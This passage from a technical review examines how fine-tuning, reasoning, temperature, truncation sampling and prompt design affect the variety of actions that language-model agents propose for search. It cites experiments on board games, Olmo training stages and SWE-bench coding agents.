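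In the third experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on programs that people had submitted to coding contests moved the same models' variety closer to that of the data, whether they started out more or less varied. Two Qwen models started out more varied than the human programmers, with ratios of 0.74 and 0.84, and ended at 0.92 and 1.00. A Gemma model started out less varied, at 1.64, and ended at 0.97.

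### Whether narrow data and short supply explain both results

Differences in the amount and variety of the fine-tuning data explain most of the disagreement. Both sides find that small datasets can make a model too narrow. The contest data contained about 1.8 million accepted Python programs for some 3,100 problems, or nearly 600 per problem, all written by people. The Nebius recipe allowed at most 30 attempts per problem, all written by models. By the theorem, a policy that learns such data well becomes as narrow as the data.

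The survey results show, however, that a state does not need several demonstrations of its own for a model to learn variety. With 3,000 examples spread over hundreds of questions and thousands of demographic groups, most prompts can have appeared with only one person's answer. The models still learned the right amount of variety because people with similar descriptions gave different answers. An agent could likewise learn from similar states in which the teacher acted differently, but a teacher that nearly always does the same thing provides almost no such examples.

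Olmo 3, the open model that Karouzos and colleagues followed through its training, allows a comparison at larger scale. Fine-tuning on 2.3 million responses from two teachers removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning. Further fine-tuning with the same method on 2.2 million examples from more varied sources restored some of that variety, leaving it 38% below the base model's. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the second round started from the already narrowed model and also removed the written reasoning from the examples.

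The remaining disagreement is about the goal. Skobelev and colleagues consider fine-tuning successful if the model's outputs are as varied as its training data. Li and colleagues want the model to keep plausible alternatives that it could produce before fine-tuning, even if they never appear in the data. For search, the second goal matters whenever the teacher produced a narrow range of actions, and collecting more attempts from the same teacher will not achieve it.

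A developer can find out whether a policy's narrow action distribution comes from its teacher by sampling both in the same held-out states. If their action entropies are similar, the policy has learned the teacher's distribution, and only more varied data or a different loss can widen it. If the policy is clearly narrower, the cause may be the filtering, too few examples or too many epochs. Checkpoints saved after each epoch help to separate these causes. If entropy keeps falling from one checkpoint to the next while the loss on held-out attempts rises, the model has trained for too many epochs, and an earlier checkpoint may still produce the missing actions.

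## How much diversity fine-tuning removes, and how much of the loss accuracy requires

A policy must lose some variety as it improves, because it stops proposing bad actions. Sha and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning removes more variety than that in tic-tac-toe and three harder variants, using a solver that lists the optimal moves. Ordinary fine-tuning removed far more variety from their models than better play required.

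### Four games and four training sets

The simplest game is ordinary tic-tac-toe. One variant extends the board to 15 cells, another uses the 12 corners of two joined cubes, and in the largest, players try to form a square on a 5 × 5 board. The solver searches the three smaller games to the end but searches only four moves ahead in the largest, so the "optimal" moves there are estimates.

The training positions came from random play. Each position had one row in the training data for every optimal move, so a position with three optimal moves had three rows in both versions. In the all-moves version, each of a position's rows showed a different optimal move. In the single-move version, they all showed the first move on the solver's list.

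Both versions came in two formats, one with the move alone and one with reasoning before it. A program wrote the reasoning, which assessed every legal move and ended by listing the optimal ones. For each game, Sha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on each of the four datasets, for 18 epochs (12 in the largest game). They tested these models and the original Qwen3-8B on 200 positions per game, sampling eight moves in each position. They recorded accuracy (the share of sampled moves that were optimal) and average action entropy.

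### Near-zero entropy after single-move training

Single-move training made the models much more accurate, especially on positions from the training data, and much less varied. When the models reasoned first, their entropy was close to zero in all four games. The reasoning in their training data listed every optimal move, so they learned to list the alternatives and then pick the same one each time.

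Reasoning lowered entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons across four games, three versions of the model, and both old and new positions. In the other three, the model was already almost deterministic without reasoning. The drop was largest in the original model, before any training on the games. Yet reasoning improved accuracy substantially only in ordinary tic-tac-toe, and in the other games it made little difference or lowered it. Sha and colleagues suggest that the model begins with a slight preference for one move and that each sentence of reasoning strengthens it, but they did not test this explanation.

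Training on all optimal moves prevented much of the collapse in entropy. With reasoning, these models had substantially higher entropy than the single-move models in every game, on both training and new positions. Their accuracy was about the same on training positions and competitive on new ones. Without reasoning, all-moves training still preserved variety, but the models were often less accurate. Only all-moves data with reasoning gave both good accuracy and a useful range of moves.

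The same pattern appeared in complete games against four programmed opponents, ranging from a random player to the solver. Single-move training raised the models' ratings but sharply reduced the number of different games they played. Their play was still well short of optimal.

Optimising the prompt also reduced diversity, even without fine-tuning. When Sha and colleagues used an automatic prompt optimiser on the original model, the model's rating rose, but the number of distinct games out of 200 played against one opponent fell from 96 to 6. The model was still weaker than a simple program that looks one move ahead.

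### The highest entropy that an accuracy allows

Suppose a position has n legal moves, k of them optimal, and the policy plays an optimal move with probability p. Its entropy is highest when it spreads p evenly over the optimal moves and the remaining 1 − p evenly over the others. This gives the ceiling that Sha and colleagues use:

H(max) = h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k)

Here h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the move will be optimal. The other two terms are the spread within the optimal moves and within the rest.

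For example, in a position with six legal moves, three of them optimal, a policy with an accuracy of 0.9 reaches the ceiling when each optimal move has a probability of 0.3 and each of the others about 0.033. The three terms are then 0.469, 1.426 and 0.158 bits, which add up to about 2.05 bits. The table compares this with other policies in the same position.

| Policy | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
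| All six moves equally likely | 50% | 2.58 bits |
| Ceiling at 90% accuracy | 90% | 2.05 bits |
| One optimal move 90% of the time, one poor move 10% | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| Three optimal moves equally likely | 100% | 1.58 bits |
| One optimal move every time | 100% | 0 bits |

Going from random to perfect play requires losing only 1 bit of entropy here. No level of accuracy requires an entropy below 1.58 bits, and the policy at 0.47 bits could have kept another 1.58 bits without playing any worse.

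Part of a gap below the ceiling can be harmless, because the ceiling also counts variety among bad moves. A policy that spreads 90% of its probability evenly over the three optimal moves and puts the other 10% on a single bad move has 1.90 bits of entropy. That is 0.16 below the ceiling, although the policy still uses every optimal move. At 60% accuracy, this harmless part can reach 0.63 bits. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by also measuring entropy among the optimal moves alone.

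The small sample also biases the entropy estimate downward. Eight draws from a policy exactly at the 2.05-bit ceiling give an average estimate of about 1.6 bits, so even a policy with no unnecessary loss would appear to fall about 0.4 bits short. This bias cannot explain estimates near zero, because a policy that played three optimal moves equally often would produce the same move in all eight draws only about once in 2,200 sets of eight.

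The ceiling should also be calculated from each position's own accuracy and then averaged. Suppose one position has a single optimal move out of six and another has five. Random play has an average accuracy of 50% across the two and an entropy of 2.58 bits in each. Using 50% in the formula for both positions gives a maximum of 2.16 bits, which is lower than the entropy random play reaches.

Sha and colleagues compared their models with this ceiling at four points in training, the first after one epoch. In most runs, entropy fell steeply in the first few epochs, faster than accuracy rose. Single-move models often became nearly deterministic long before they played well, while all-moves models stayed closer to the ceiling throughout. An agent developer who wants to stop training before entropy collapses may therefore need more than one checkpoint per epoch. Saving several within the first epoch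 would show how early the collapse begins.

### Limits of the board-game results

The single-move labels in this experiment reduce diversity more than most agent training does. Because the label was always the first optimal move on the solver's list, a model could learn the rule "find the optimal moves and play the first". Its near-zero entropy on new positions may result from learning that rule correctly. A teacher that picked one optimal move at random for each position would be closer to real agent data, where similar states are sometimes followed by different actions. Sha and colleagues did not test such a teacher, but the survey experiments of Skobelev and colleagues suggest it would narrow the model's choices less.

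All the fine-tuning used one 8-billion-parameter model, and the games were small and deterministic. The model saw only the current board, whereas a coding agent has a long history that differs between attempts. Sha and colleagues plot the entropies but do not tabulate them, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size in bits.

### Which training stage loses the variety

A model used in an agent has usually gone through several kinds of training. Karouzos and colleagues measured how varied the responses were from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, on 15 tasks ranging from writing summaries to writing programs. They drew 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any written reasoning before comparing them.

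Two of the model's lineages, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally reinforcement learning. Think learned to reason before answering, and Instruct started from Think's SFT model. A third lineage, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the changes in variety of meaning as percentages of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks.

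| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of diversity in both lineages that used it. DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left. The two ended at almost the same level despite their different data.

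These percentages are based on the average distance between numerical representations of the responses' meanings, which fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. A related measure, the effective number of different responses among the 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was only 1.3 for Think.

RL-Zero, which skips SFT, kept nearly all of the base model's variety but was less accurate than Think. Its versions answered 50 to 61% of the GSM8K problems correctly with one sample, compared with 93% for Think.

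An independent test of the earlier Olmo 2 also found the largest loss at SFT. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, drew ten responses per prompt from each training stage and measured how well another language model could predict each response after reading the others, which is easier when the responses are similar. The score also accounts for how plausible each response is by itself, so that random text does not count as varied. On 150 general instructions, the score fell from 0.481 in the base model to 0.329 after SFT, about three-quarters of the total loss, then to 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning.

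Both tests compare written answers. They show developers which stage to check for a collapse, but cannot predict how many distinct actions an agent will lose.

### How much of the lost variety was wrong answers

Karouzos and colleagues use the term "quality control" for the variety lost because the model makes fewer different mistakes. The rest of the loss, narrowing among correct answers, made up 57 to 64% of the total in mathematics but less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The base model rarely wrote a working program on HumanEval, so most of its variety consisted of failures.

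These shares depend on how they are calculated. For the short programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues put the narrowing among correct answers at 38%. But in the Think lineage, the average score fell from 0.291 to 0.089 for all answers and from 0.196 to 0.064 for correct ones, and the second drop is about 65% of the first. The safer conclusion is that quality control explains a large part of the loss on some tasks and little on others, such as instruction following.

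### What reasoning does to the next action

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and on a simulated web shop. At each step they measured the average entropy of the tokens in the action, with and without reasoning before it. In ALFWorld, reasoning lowered this entropy through most of training. The values were small in both cases, on a graph marked from 0.05 to 0.15 per token.

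The effect on success depended on the training method. The table gives success rates in ALFWorld. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task.

| Model size and training | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, SFT | 39.7% | 19.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, SFT | 63.8% | 46.4% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 72.8% | 83.6% |
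| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 77.6% | 86.8% |

Reasoning raised the SFT agents' scores by 17 to 20 percentage points, so removing it to gain variety would not have been worthwhile. Zhang and Zhang attribute the opposite result under GRPO to exploration, since reinforcement learning can reward a good action only if the agent tries it. In their method, the agent chooses its action before writing the reasoning early in training and returns to the usual order later. This raised the smaller model's success from 73% to 83%.

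Their entropy measurement overstates what a search would lose. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DualSpec*, point to a standard result of information theory, that knowing the reasoning cannot on average raise the entropy of the action:

H(action | reasoning) ≤ H(action)

Zhang and Zhang measured the entropy of the action after a single piece of reasoning. Their figures can fall even when a search that generates new reasoning for every candidate has just as many actions to choose from. Suppose an agent writes half the time that it will rerun the tests and half the time that it will open the file, and then always does what it wrote. The entropy of the action is zero once the reasoning is fixed, but it is 1 bit when the reasoning is generated anew for each candidate, because both actions still occur equally often.

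The board-game result does not have this problem, because Sha and colleagues sampled the whole response eight times, including the reasoning. They still found fewer distinct moves in 21 of 24 comparisons, which is therefore stronger evidence that reasoning can narrow a search.

How much reasoning narrows the choice also depends on the kind of action. Zhong and colleagues compared two actions of web research agents: writing a search query, which is the more open choice, and choosing a page to visit. Reasoning made the agents much more certain of their queries but only slightly more certain of their page choices. With one model on a set of 103 questions, leaving out the reasoning before queries lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 57.3%, while leaving it out before visits changed the score by only one question.

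Turning reasoning off does not reliably restore variety. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning, GSM8K accuracy fell by 18 percentage points and the answers became no more varied. They conclude that the collapse in variety is in the model's weights, but their table includes an exception. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, the final model's variety score rose from 0.091 to 0.220, close to the base model's 0.279. The summaries also got worse, and the share that a judge preferred to the reference fell from 98% to 50%.

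### Whether lower diversity is simply better play

A policy that has found the right action loses no accuracy on a single attempt by always choosing it. In the mazes of *BODHI*, the model trained by reinforcement learning was less diverse in its actions than the model trained to imitate solutions, but it reached the exit 13.0% of the time, compared with 7.6%. At dead ends, it gave the necessary step back an average probability of 15%, while the imitation-trained model gave it less than 1%.

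But when the experimenters blocked illegal moves for both models, the imitator solved 62.6% of the mazes, while the reinforcement-learning model, which had also lost valid moves, solved only 39.2%. Part of the imitator's advantage may have come from wandering until it reached the exit, which is possible in a maze but seldom in a terminal. The experiment compares two trained models, so it does not measure what SFT removed from the base model.

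In the board games, models trained on all optimal moves were about as accurate on the training positions as the single-move models and had clearly higher entropy, so the loss of entropy was not necessary for that accuracy. The original model also lost variety when it reasoned, in games where reasoning hardly improved its accuracy.

Losing diversity hurts a search in the states where the policy's most likely action is wrong. A policy with near-zero entropy repeats the same mistake there on almost every draw, so its coverage is barely higher than its accuracy. Sha and colleagues do not report coverage, so we can't tell from their results in how many positions a search could have corrected the policy's mistake.

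Karouzos and colleagues do report coverage for algebra problems. The Think model without reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both solved about 49% with one sample. With 16 samples per problem, the Think model solved 68% at least once and the RL-Zero model solved 79%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were also about twice as varied. Diversity may not explain the whole gap in coverage, because the models differ in other ways and answering without reasoning is unusual for a model trained to reason. Even so, measuring accuracy with one sample would have missed the RL-Zero model's clear advantage when several candidates are sampled.

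## Raising the temperature

The simplest way to get more varied actions is to raise the temperature, which means changing one number in the call, with no new prompt or training. A higher temperature makes every unlikely token more probable, including both good alternatives and tokens that would make an action unusable. If fine-tuning has left the good alternatives with very little probability, only a narrow range of temperatures produces them while keeping the actions usable, and sometimes no temperature does.

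### A sharp distribution at higher temperatures

Suppose that at T = 1 the model gives the leading token a probability of 0.9699 and three valid alternatives 0.01 each. Another 100,000 junk tokens, such as stray letters from another alphabet, have a probability of one in a billion each. Dividing the scores by T is equivalent to raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to one:

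p(i, T) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

At T = 1.5, we raise each probability to the power 2/3. The leading token's 0.9699 becomes 0.980, each alternative's 0.01 becomes 0.046, and each junk token's value becomes 0.000001. The three alternatives now add up to 0.139 and the junk to 0.100, for a total of 1.219. After dividing by that total, the leading token has about 80% of the probability, the alternatives 11% and the junk 8%.

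At T = 2, each junk token is still about 31,000 times less likely than the leading token, but there are 100,000 of them. Together they have 71% of the probability, while the leading token has 22% and the alternatives have 7%. The alternatives' share peaks at about 12% near T = 1.6.

### Long commands and short moves

An 8% chance of junk at each token compounds over a whole command. Suppose a command has 12 tokens, and the first chooses between the four actions. Suppose also that the other 11 positions have the same distribution as the first, and that only a junk token ruins the command. At T = 1.5, the chance of producing all 12 tokens without junk is 0.918¹², or 36%. For a 40-token command it is 3%.

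The last column of the table gives the chance that eight draws include at least one working command that starts with an alternative token.

| T | Leading token | Three alternatives | Junk | 12 tokens without junk | Working alternative in 8 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.01% | 99.9% | 22% |
| 1.2 | 93.5% | 6.2% | 0.3% | 96% | 39% |
| 1.3 | 90.8% | 8.1% | 1.1% | 87% | 45% |
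| 1.5 | 80.4% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 36% | 31% |
| 2.0 | 22.1% | 6.7% | 71.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The best temperature for the whole command is about 1.3, compared with 1.6 for a single token. The model is more certain at many positions in a real command than it is at these, so the exact optimum will differ, but longer actions always need a lower temperature. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested three models on two question sets at up to T = 2, and each model collapsed at a lower temperature on the set whose answers were about twice as long.

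Short actions from a fixed list, such as moves in a board game, can work at much higher temperatures. Sampling can go wrong only once in a one-token move, and the program can discard an illegal move and draw again. It can also block every token that is not on the list. When only the four valid tokens remain, T = 3 gives the leading token 61% and the other three a combined 39%. Eight draws then contain three distinct moves on average, compared with 1.23 at T = 1.

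Written reasoning removes much of this advantage. At the junk rate for T = 1.3, only 11% of 200-token reasoning passages would contain no junk. A junk token in the reasoning may do no harm, but it can also derail everything after it. This is one reason to consider separate temperatures for the reasoning and the action.

### How truncation can remove every alternative

Programs that run language models usually combine temperature with truncation, which drops unlikely tokens before sampling and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *Control the Temperature* (2025) describes the common truncation rules. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p adds tokens from most to least probable until their total probability reaches p. Min-p, which *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the leading token's, so it keeps more tokens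 when the leading token is less probable.

These rules can remove the alternatives that a search needs. With top-p at 0.95, the leading token's probability of 0.9699 reaches the limit by itself, so the program drops the three alternatives along with the junk, and every draw returns the same token. Min-p at 0.1 has the same effect, since its threshold is 0.097 and the alternatives each have a probability of 0.01. Lowering min-p to 0.01 would barely keep them.

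A developer can run into this problem without choosing any truncation. The server of llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models, defaults to top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05. Anyone measuring how narrow a policy is should therefore switch truncation off explicitly, because otherwise the narrowness may come only from the sampler.

### Which comes first, temperature or truncation

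The effect of a higher temperature depends on whether the sampler applies it before or after truncation. By default, llama.cpp truncates first. In the example, top-p at 0.95 then leaves only one token, so raising the temperature has no effect.

Three other common programs, HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang, apply the temperature first, so the truncation rule works on an already flatter distribution. At T = 1.4, top-p at 0.95 happens to keep exactly the four valid tokens. At T = 1.5 it also keeps about 39,000 junk tokens, and at T = 2 about 93,000.

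Real models behave in much the same way. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens that each rule kept while ten models wrote stories. Between T = 1 and T = 2, the median rose from 2 tokens to about 90,000 for top-p at 0.9, and from 1 to 14 for min-p at 0.1.

They then reversed the order, truncating at T = 1 and applying the temperature to the remaining tokens. On tasks with long structured output, such as turning a web page into a table, this change raised the score of min-p at T = 2 from 15% to 25%, and that of top-p 0.95 at T = 1.5 from 1% to 25%.

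For search, it is useful to truncate loosely before raising the temperature. In the example, applying min-p at 0.01 first keeps the four valid tokens and removes the junk. T = 2 then gives the leading token 77% of the probability and the other three a combined 23%.

### Coding agents at high temperature

Roush and colleagues also ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues whose fixes are checked with the repository's own tests. The table shows the share of 100 issues that agents using Qwen3.5-9B solved, with temperature applied first. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose score lies within n standard deviations of the highest score. Because temperature scales the gaps between scores and their standard deviation by the same factor, this rule keeps the same tokens at every temperature.

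| Truncation | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 35% | 50% | 16% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 36% | 45% | 51% |

The failures were mostly malformed commands. Across three Qwen3.5 models at T = 1.5, agents using top-p averaged 6.6 commands that the program could not parse per task, compared with 0.08 for top-nσ.

Min-p and top-nσ score higher above T = 1, but much of the gain probably comes from the 250-step limit. At T = 1, some attempts ran out of steps before submitting a fix. In a separate test on 50 issues with 500 steps and a longer history, min-p rose only from 46% to 48% between T = 1 and T = 1.5, and top-nσ stayed at 52%.

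The scores also don't show that these agents considered more actions. When the models wrote stories, top-nσ kept a median of one token per step, so on most steps the temperature could not affect which token was chosen. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes another rule that separates truncation from temperature, and text sampled with it at T = 10 still won 52.8% of comparisons with greedy output. Such samplers may make extreme temperatures safe by removing most of their effect.

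Forcing the sampler to keep at least two tokens at every position does not solve this. When Roush and colleagues added this rule to top-nσ, agents solved only 42% of issues at T = 1.5 and 22% at T = 2. Format errors rose from 0.04 to 1.4 per task at T = 1.5, and from 0.06 to 9.6 at T = 2. At many positions in a command only one token is correct, and the rule keeps a second token there as well as at the few positions where the agent has a real choice.

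How high the temperature can go also depends on the model. Gemma-4-31B solved 49 to 55% of the issues at T = 1.5 under every truncation rule, including top-p. Roush and colleagues suspect this is because Gemma limits how large its final scores can get, which keeps the distribution peaked. In La Rosa's tests of thirteen open models without truncation, six lost 17 to 38 percentage points on difficult multiple-choice questions between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. Two models with the same base but different later training lost 38 and 19 points, so a developer cannot assume that a fine-tuned model tolerates the same temperature as the original.

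### Why coverage rises and then falls

*Improving Diversity in Language Models: When Temperature Fails, Change the Loss* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) explains in general terms why raising the temperature so often fails to add useful variety. The paper compares the model's distribution Q with a reference distribution P of acceptable outputs. Precision is the share of the model's outputs that are acceptable, and recall is the share of the acceptable outputs that the model covers.

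Softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability, so in a literal sense every model covers everything. Verine and colleagues therefore use graded versions of the two measures:

precision(λ) = Σ min(λP(x), Q(x))

recall(λ) = Σ min(P(x), Q(x)/λ)

A large λ shows how much of the model's probability falls on unacceptable outputs, and a small λ shows which acceptable outputs it has nearly lost. Their theorem puts a ceiling on both measures at any temperature. If each of L positions allows K acceptable tokens out of a vocabulary of V, and Z is the largest gap between any two scores, then

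precision(λ) ≤ ((K/V) · e^(Z/T))^L

and recall(λ) is at most this quantity divided by λ. As T rises, the exponential shrinks towards 1 and the ceiling falls towards (K/V)^L, the success rate of picking tokens at random. In the example above, K is 4, V is about 100,000 and Z is about 20.7. At T = 3 the ceiling on precision is 4% for one token and 0.16% for two. At T = 2 it is above 100% and so rules nothing out, which makes the theorem a statement about very high temperatures.

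A simplified case shows the effect of moderate temperatures. The model is correct everywhere except at two positions. At one it gives some valid tokens too little probability, and at the other it gives invalid tokens a little probability. Raising the temperature corrects the first error and enlarges the second. Recall typically rises to a peak and then falls below its level at T = 1. This fall below the T = 1 level is certain when valid tokens are a tiny part of the vocabulary or when the model was already close to correct.

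Both conditions are likely to hold for commands. Verine and colleagues, using a strong model as the reference, estimate that 0.03% of the vocabulary covers 90% of the probability in competition programs, compared with 3.9% in stories. Code therefore has far more wrong tokens for each valid one.

In the paper's experiments, the recall of a small model trained on multiplication rose and then fell as temperature increased, as predicted. On competition programming problems, the recall of Llama 3.1 models rose little or not at all before falling. Truncation did not improve coverage either. On story writing at T = 1, top-p sampling at 0.9 lowered recall from 0.086 to 0.058.

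For programs, however, they define recall as the share of problems solved within 100 samples minus the share solved with one. This difference can rise just because the first sample gets worse. On a set of short programming exercises, an ordinarily fine-tuned Olmo-1B solved 42% with one sample at T = 1 and had a recall of 37%, so it solved about 79% within 100 samples. At T = 1.6 it solved 20% with one sample and had a recall of 47%, so it solved about 67% within 100. Recall therefore rose by 10 points even though the share of problems solved within 100 samples fell by about 12. The results for the two temperatures come from separate tables that don't fully agree on another model, but that disagreement is smaller than 12 points.

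Their remedy is to train for recall, so that the model has more alternatives to sample at a higher temperature. One of their losses multiplies each token's loss by q^(1−α), where q is the probability the model currently gives the token. With α above 1, tokens in the examples that the model gives low probability count for more. The results are mixed on the share of exercises solved within 100 samples, which is the relevant measure for search. With α = 1.4, that share fell from about 79% to 76% for Olmo-1B but rose from about 48% to 52% for a version of Llama 3.1.

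### How much variety heat adds in practice

Sha and colleagues ran the clearest test on a fine-tuned policy, using board games. They sampled the original Qwen3-8B and a version fine-tuned in the ordinary way at three temperatures, without reasoning. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the original model's entropy by 0.727 but the fine-tuned model's by only 0.088. Raising it again to 1.3 increased the original model's entropy by another 0.481. They conclude that temperature alone cannot undo the collapse in entropy.

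This difference is expected from the arithmetic. At T = 2, a 70/30 choice becomes 60/40, but a 99.9/0.1 choice only becomes 97/3. Raising the temperature therefore has the least effect on nearly deterministic policies, which most need more diversity.

Gains are also small when the output is free text. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) collected 990 ideas for fitness products at each temperature and sorted them by purpose, appeal and form. Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories from 22 to 23 and of combinations from 89 to 97. People who produced the same number of ideas reached 28 categories and 209 combinations. At a temperature of 2.0, the text was often too garbled to classify.

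In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) found a similar result for stories by Llama-3.1-8B. The average distance in meaning between stories rose from 0.116 at T = 0.8 to 0.138 at T = 1.2. A version they trained for variety scored 0.215 at T = 0.8, so training increased diversity much more than raising the temperature to 1.2 did.

### When the decision does not depend on the sampled tokens

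In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) tested whether temperature changes an agent's decisions or only its wording. Their agent, based on the open model Mixtral-8x7B, repeatedly wrote a short thought and then chose between two buttons that gave random rewards. Even when both buttons gave the same average reward, the agent usually settled on one after a few rounds.

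Raising the temperature barely changed the entropy of the agent's choices until the program could no longer extract a choice from the text. To see where the decision arose, Rahn and colleagues stopped the response after each token and had the model complete it 20 times. In an example from round 4, the words of the thought gradually determined which button the agent would press. By round 17, the agent chose the same button whatever the thought contained.

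They then changed the model's internal activations directly. They recorded activations just before many choices, subtracted each run's average, and averaged the results, giving more weight to moments when the agent's choices had been more varied. Adding the resulting vector to a middle layer during generation made the choices much more varied while most responses remained valid. The agent also mentioned variability and further testing more often in its thoughts. A shuffled version of the vector had no effect.

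This is a 2024 result on older models and a task with only two actions. The method also needs access to the model's activations, which most commercial services don't offer. The result doesn't prove that temperature can never change a decision. If the other button had a probability of one in a million, T = 1.5 would raise it only to about one in ten thousand, which would look like no effect in 25 samples per round.

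Later work suggests the same, although none of it repeats the experiment on a current coding or phone agent. *DORA Explorer* (2026) argues that a high-temperature sample may differ in wording but still produce the same action, or no valid action, so a program should select for variety among complete actions. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that, in conversations between models, T = 2 made separate runs of some models unexpectedly similar in meaning. With two models, runs at T = 0 differed more than runs at some higher temperatures, because each run began with different names in the prompt. Even a small change in the prompt can therefore produce variety that token sampling does not.

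### Finding the right temperature

To choose a temperature, a developer can count the distinct actions again on the saved states at several settings. Reasonable values are 0.7, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, with the truncation rule and its order relative to temperature held fixed and recorded. Repeating the sweep with a looser truncation rule shows whether truncation was excluding other actions.

The share of responses that the program cannot parse and the share that reach the length limit are warning signs that can be measured without labels. In La Rosa's tests, changes in these rates between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3 separated the models that collapsed from those that didn't. The rates have to be compared with those of the same model at a low temperature, because two of the models already reached the limit on 29% and 47% of the multiple-choice questions at T = 0.7. Once either rate rises sharply, there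 is no point in testing higher temperatures.

At each remaining temperature, the developer records the number of distinct valid actions and the coverage, and should choose the setting based on coverage. Choosing by entropy alone would lead to the wrong setting, because in the worked example the entropy of the token distribution rises from 0.24 bits at T = 1 to 13 bits at T = 2, where almost every command fails.

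The best two or three settings then need testing on whole tasks, because tests on single states do not measure how small errors build up over a long history or how often the selector picks a bad candidate. The best temperature may be lower than expected, and one-step lookahead for coding agents has worked best at 0.9. If the distinct count stays flat until responses begin to break, raising the temperature will not produce the alternatives, and the developer has to change the prompt or the training instead. Those changes are the only option for models with no temperature setting, such as OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-5.6-sol, which Deng and colleagues used to check their results.

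## Asking for different actions in the prompt

A developer can also get different candidate actions by changing what the prompt requests or shows, an approach called instruction-based diversification. The temperature can then stay low enough for commands to remain usable. However, the approach depends on the model's ability to follow instructions, which fine-tuning on a single response format can weaken.

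### Why a different prompt produces a different action

Independent sampling draws every candidate from the same distribution, π(a | h), where h is the history. If the program adds text c to the prompt, the model computes new scores, and the candidate comes from π(a | h, c). In a list, each item also depends on the items before it:

π(a₁, …, a(K) | h, c) = π(a₁ | h, c) · π(a₂ | h, c, a₁) · …

The policy that gives one command a probability of 0.97 and three valid alternatives 0.01 each produces 1.23 distinct actions on average in eight independent draws. If the model instead writes a list and never repeats an item, the three alternatives have a probability of one-third each once it has written the usual command, and a list of four contains all four actions. The junk tokens from the temperature example stay rare, with about 0.3% of the probability at the second item, compared with 8% when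 sampling at T = 1.5. This is the ideal case, since a real model doesn't delete an option and rescale the rest, but it shows how an unlikely action can become a likely second item.

A model that always writes its most likely response will tell the same joke every time it is asked for one joke. If it is asked for five jokes, its most likely response is a list of five. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) describes this as different prompts collapsing to different modes, where a mode is the most likely output.

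Their theory concerns training on human preferences. They looked at 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had marked as equally correct, and found that the raters preferred the more typical text. If a reward includes α times the log-probability of the text under the original model, and training penalises departures from that model with weight β, the best policy for equally good answers is

π(y | x) ∝ π(original)(y | x)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

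This is the same as sampling the original model at a temperature of 1/γ, which is 0.5 when α equals β. The derivation does not cover SFT, which can also damage the model's ability to write the list.

### Four ways to ask

The table gives an example of each form for a coding agent that needs eight candidates.

| Form | Example wording | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| List in one call | "Propose up to eight next commands. Each must do something the others do not." | 1 |
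| One at a time | "These commands are already on the list: … Propose one that does something else." | 8, in sequence |
| Varied prompts or roles | "Reproduce the error first" in one call, "Read the code that raised it" in another | 8, in parallel |
| List with stated probabilities | "Propose up to eight next commands, each with its probability." | 1 |

Asking for all the commands in one list takes the fewest tokens. If the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning and each command has 30, eight separate calls produce 1,840 tokens and one list of eight produces 440. The list takes fewer tokens because the commands share the same reasoning, but this is also its main weakness. If the model misdiagnoses the bug in that reasoning, all eight commands may target the wrong cause. Asking for a different possible cause with each command reduces this risk.

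Requesting a long list can also lower the quality of the responses. Zhang and colleagues observed this when they requested too many at once, so they split large batches over several calls. Generating N candidates at k per call takes N/k calls, rounded up.

Proposing actions one at a time takes longer than varying the prompt, because each call has to wait for the previous one, while varied prompts can run in parallel. With either method, the text that changes should come after the history, so that the server can reuse its processing of everything before that text. If each prompt starts with a different role, the server has to process the whole history again.

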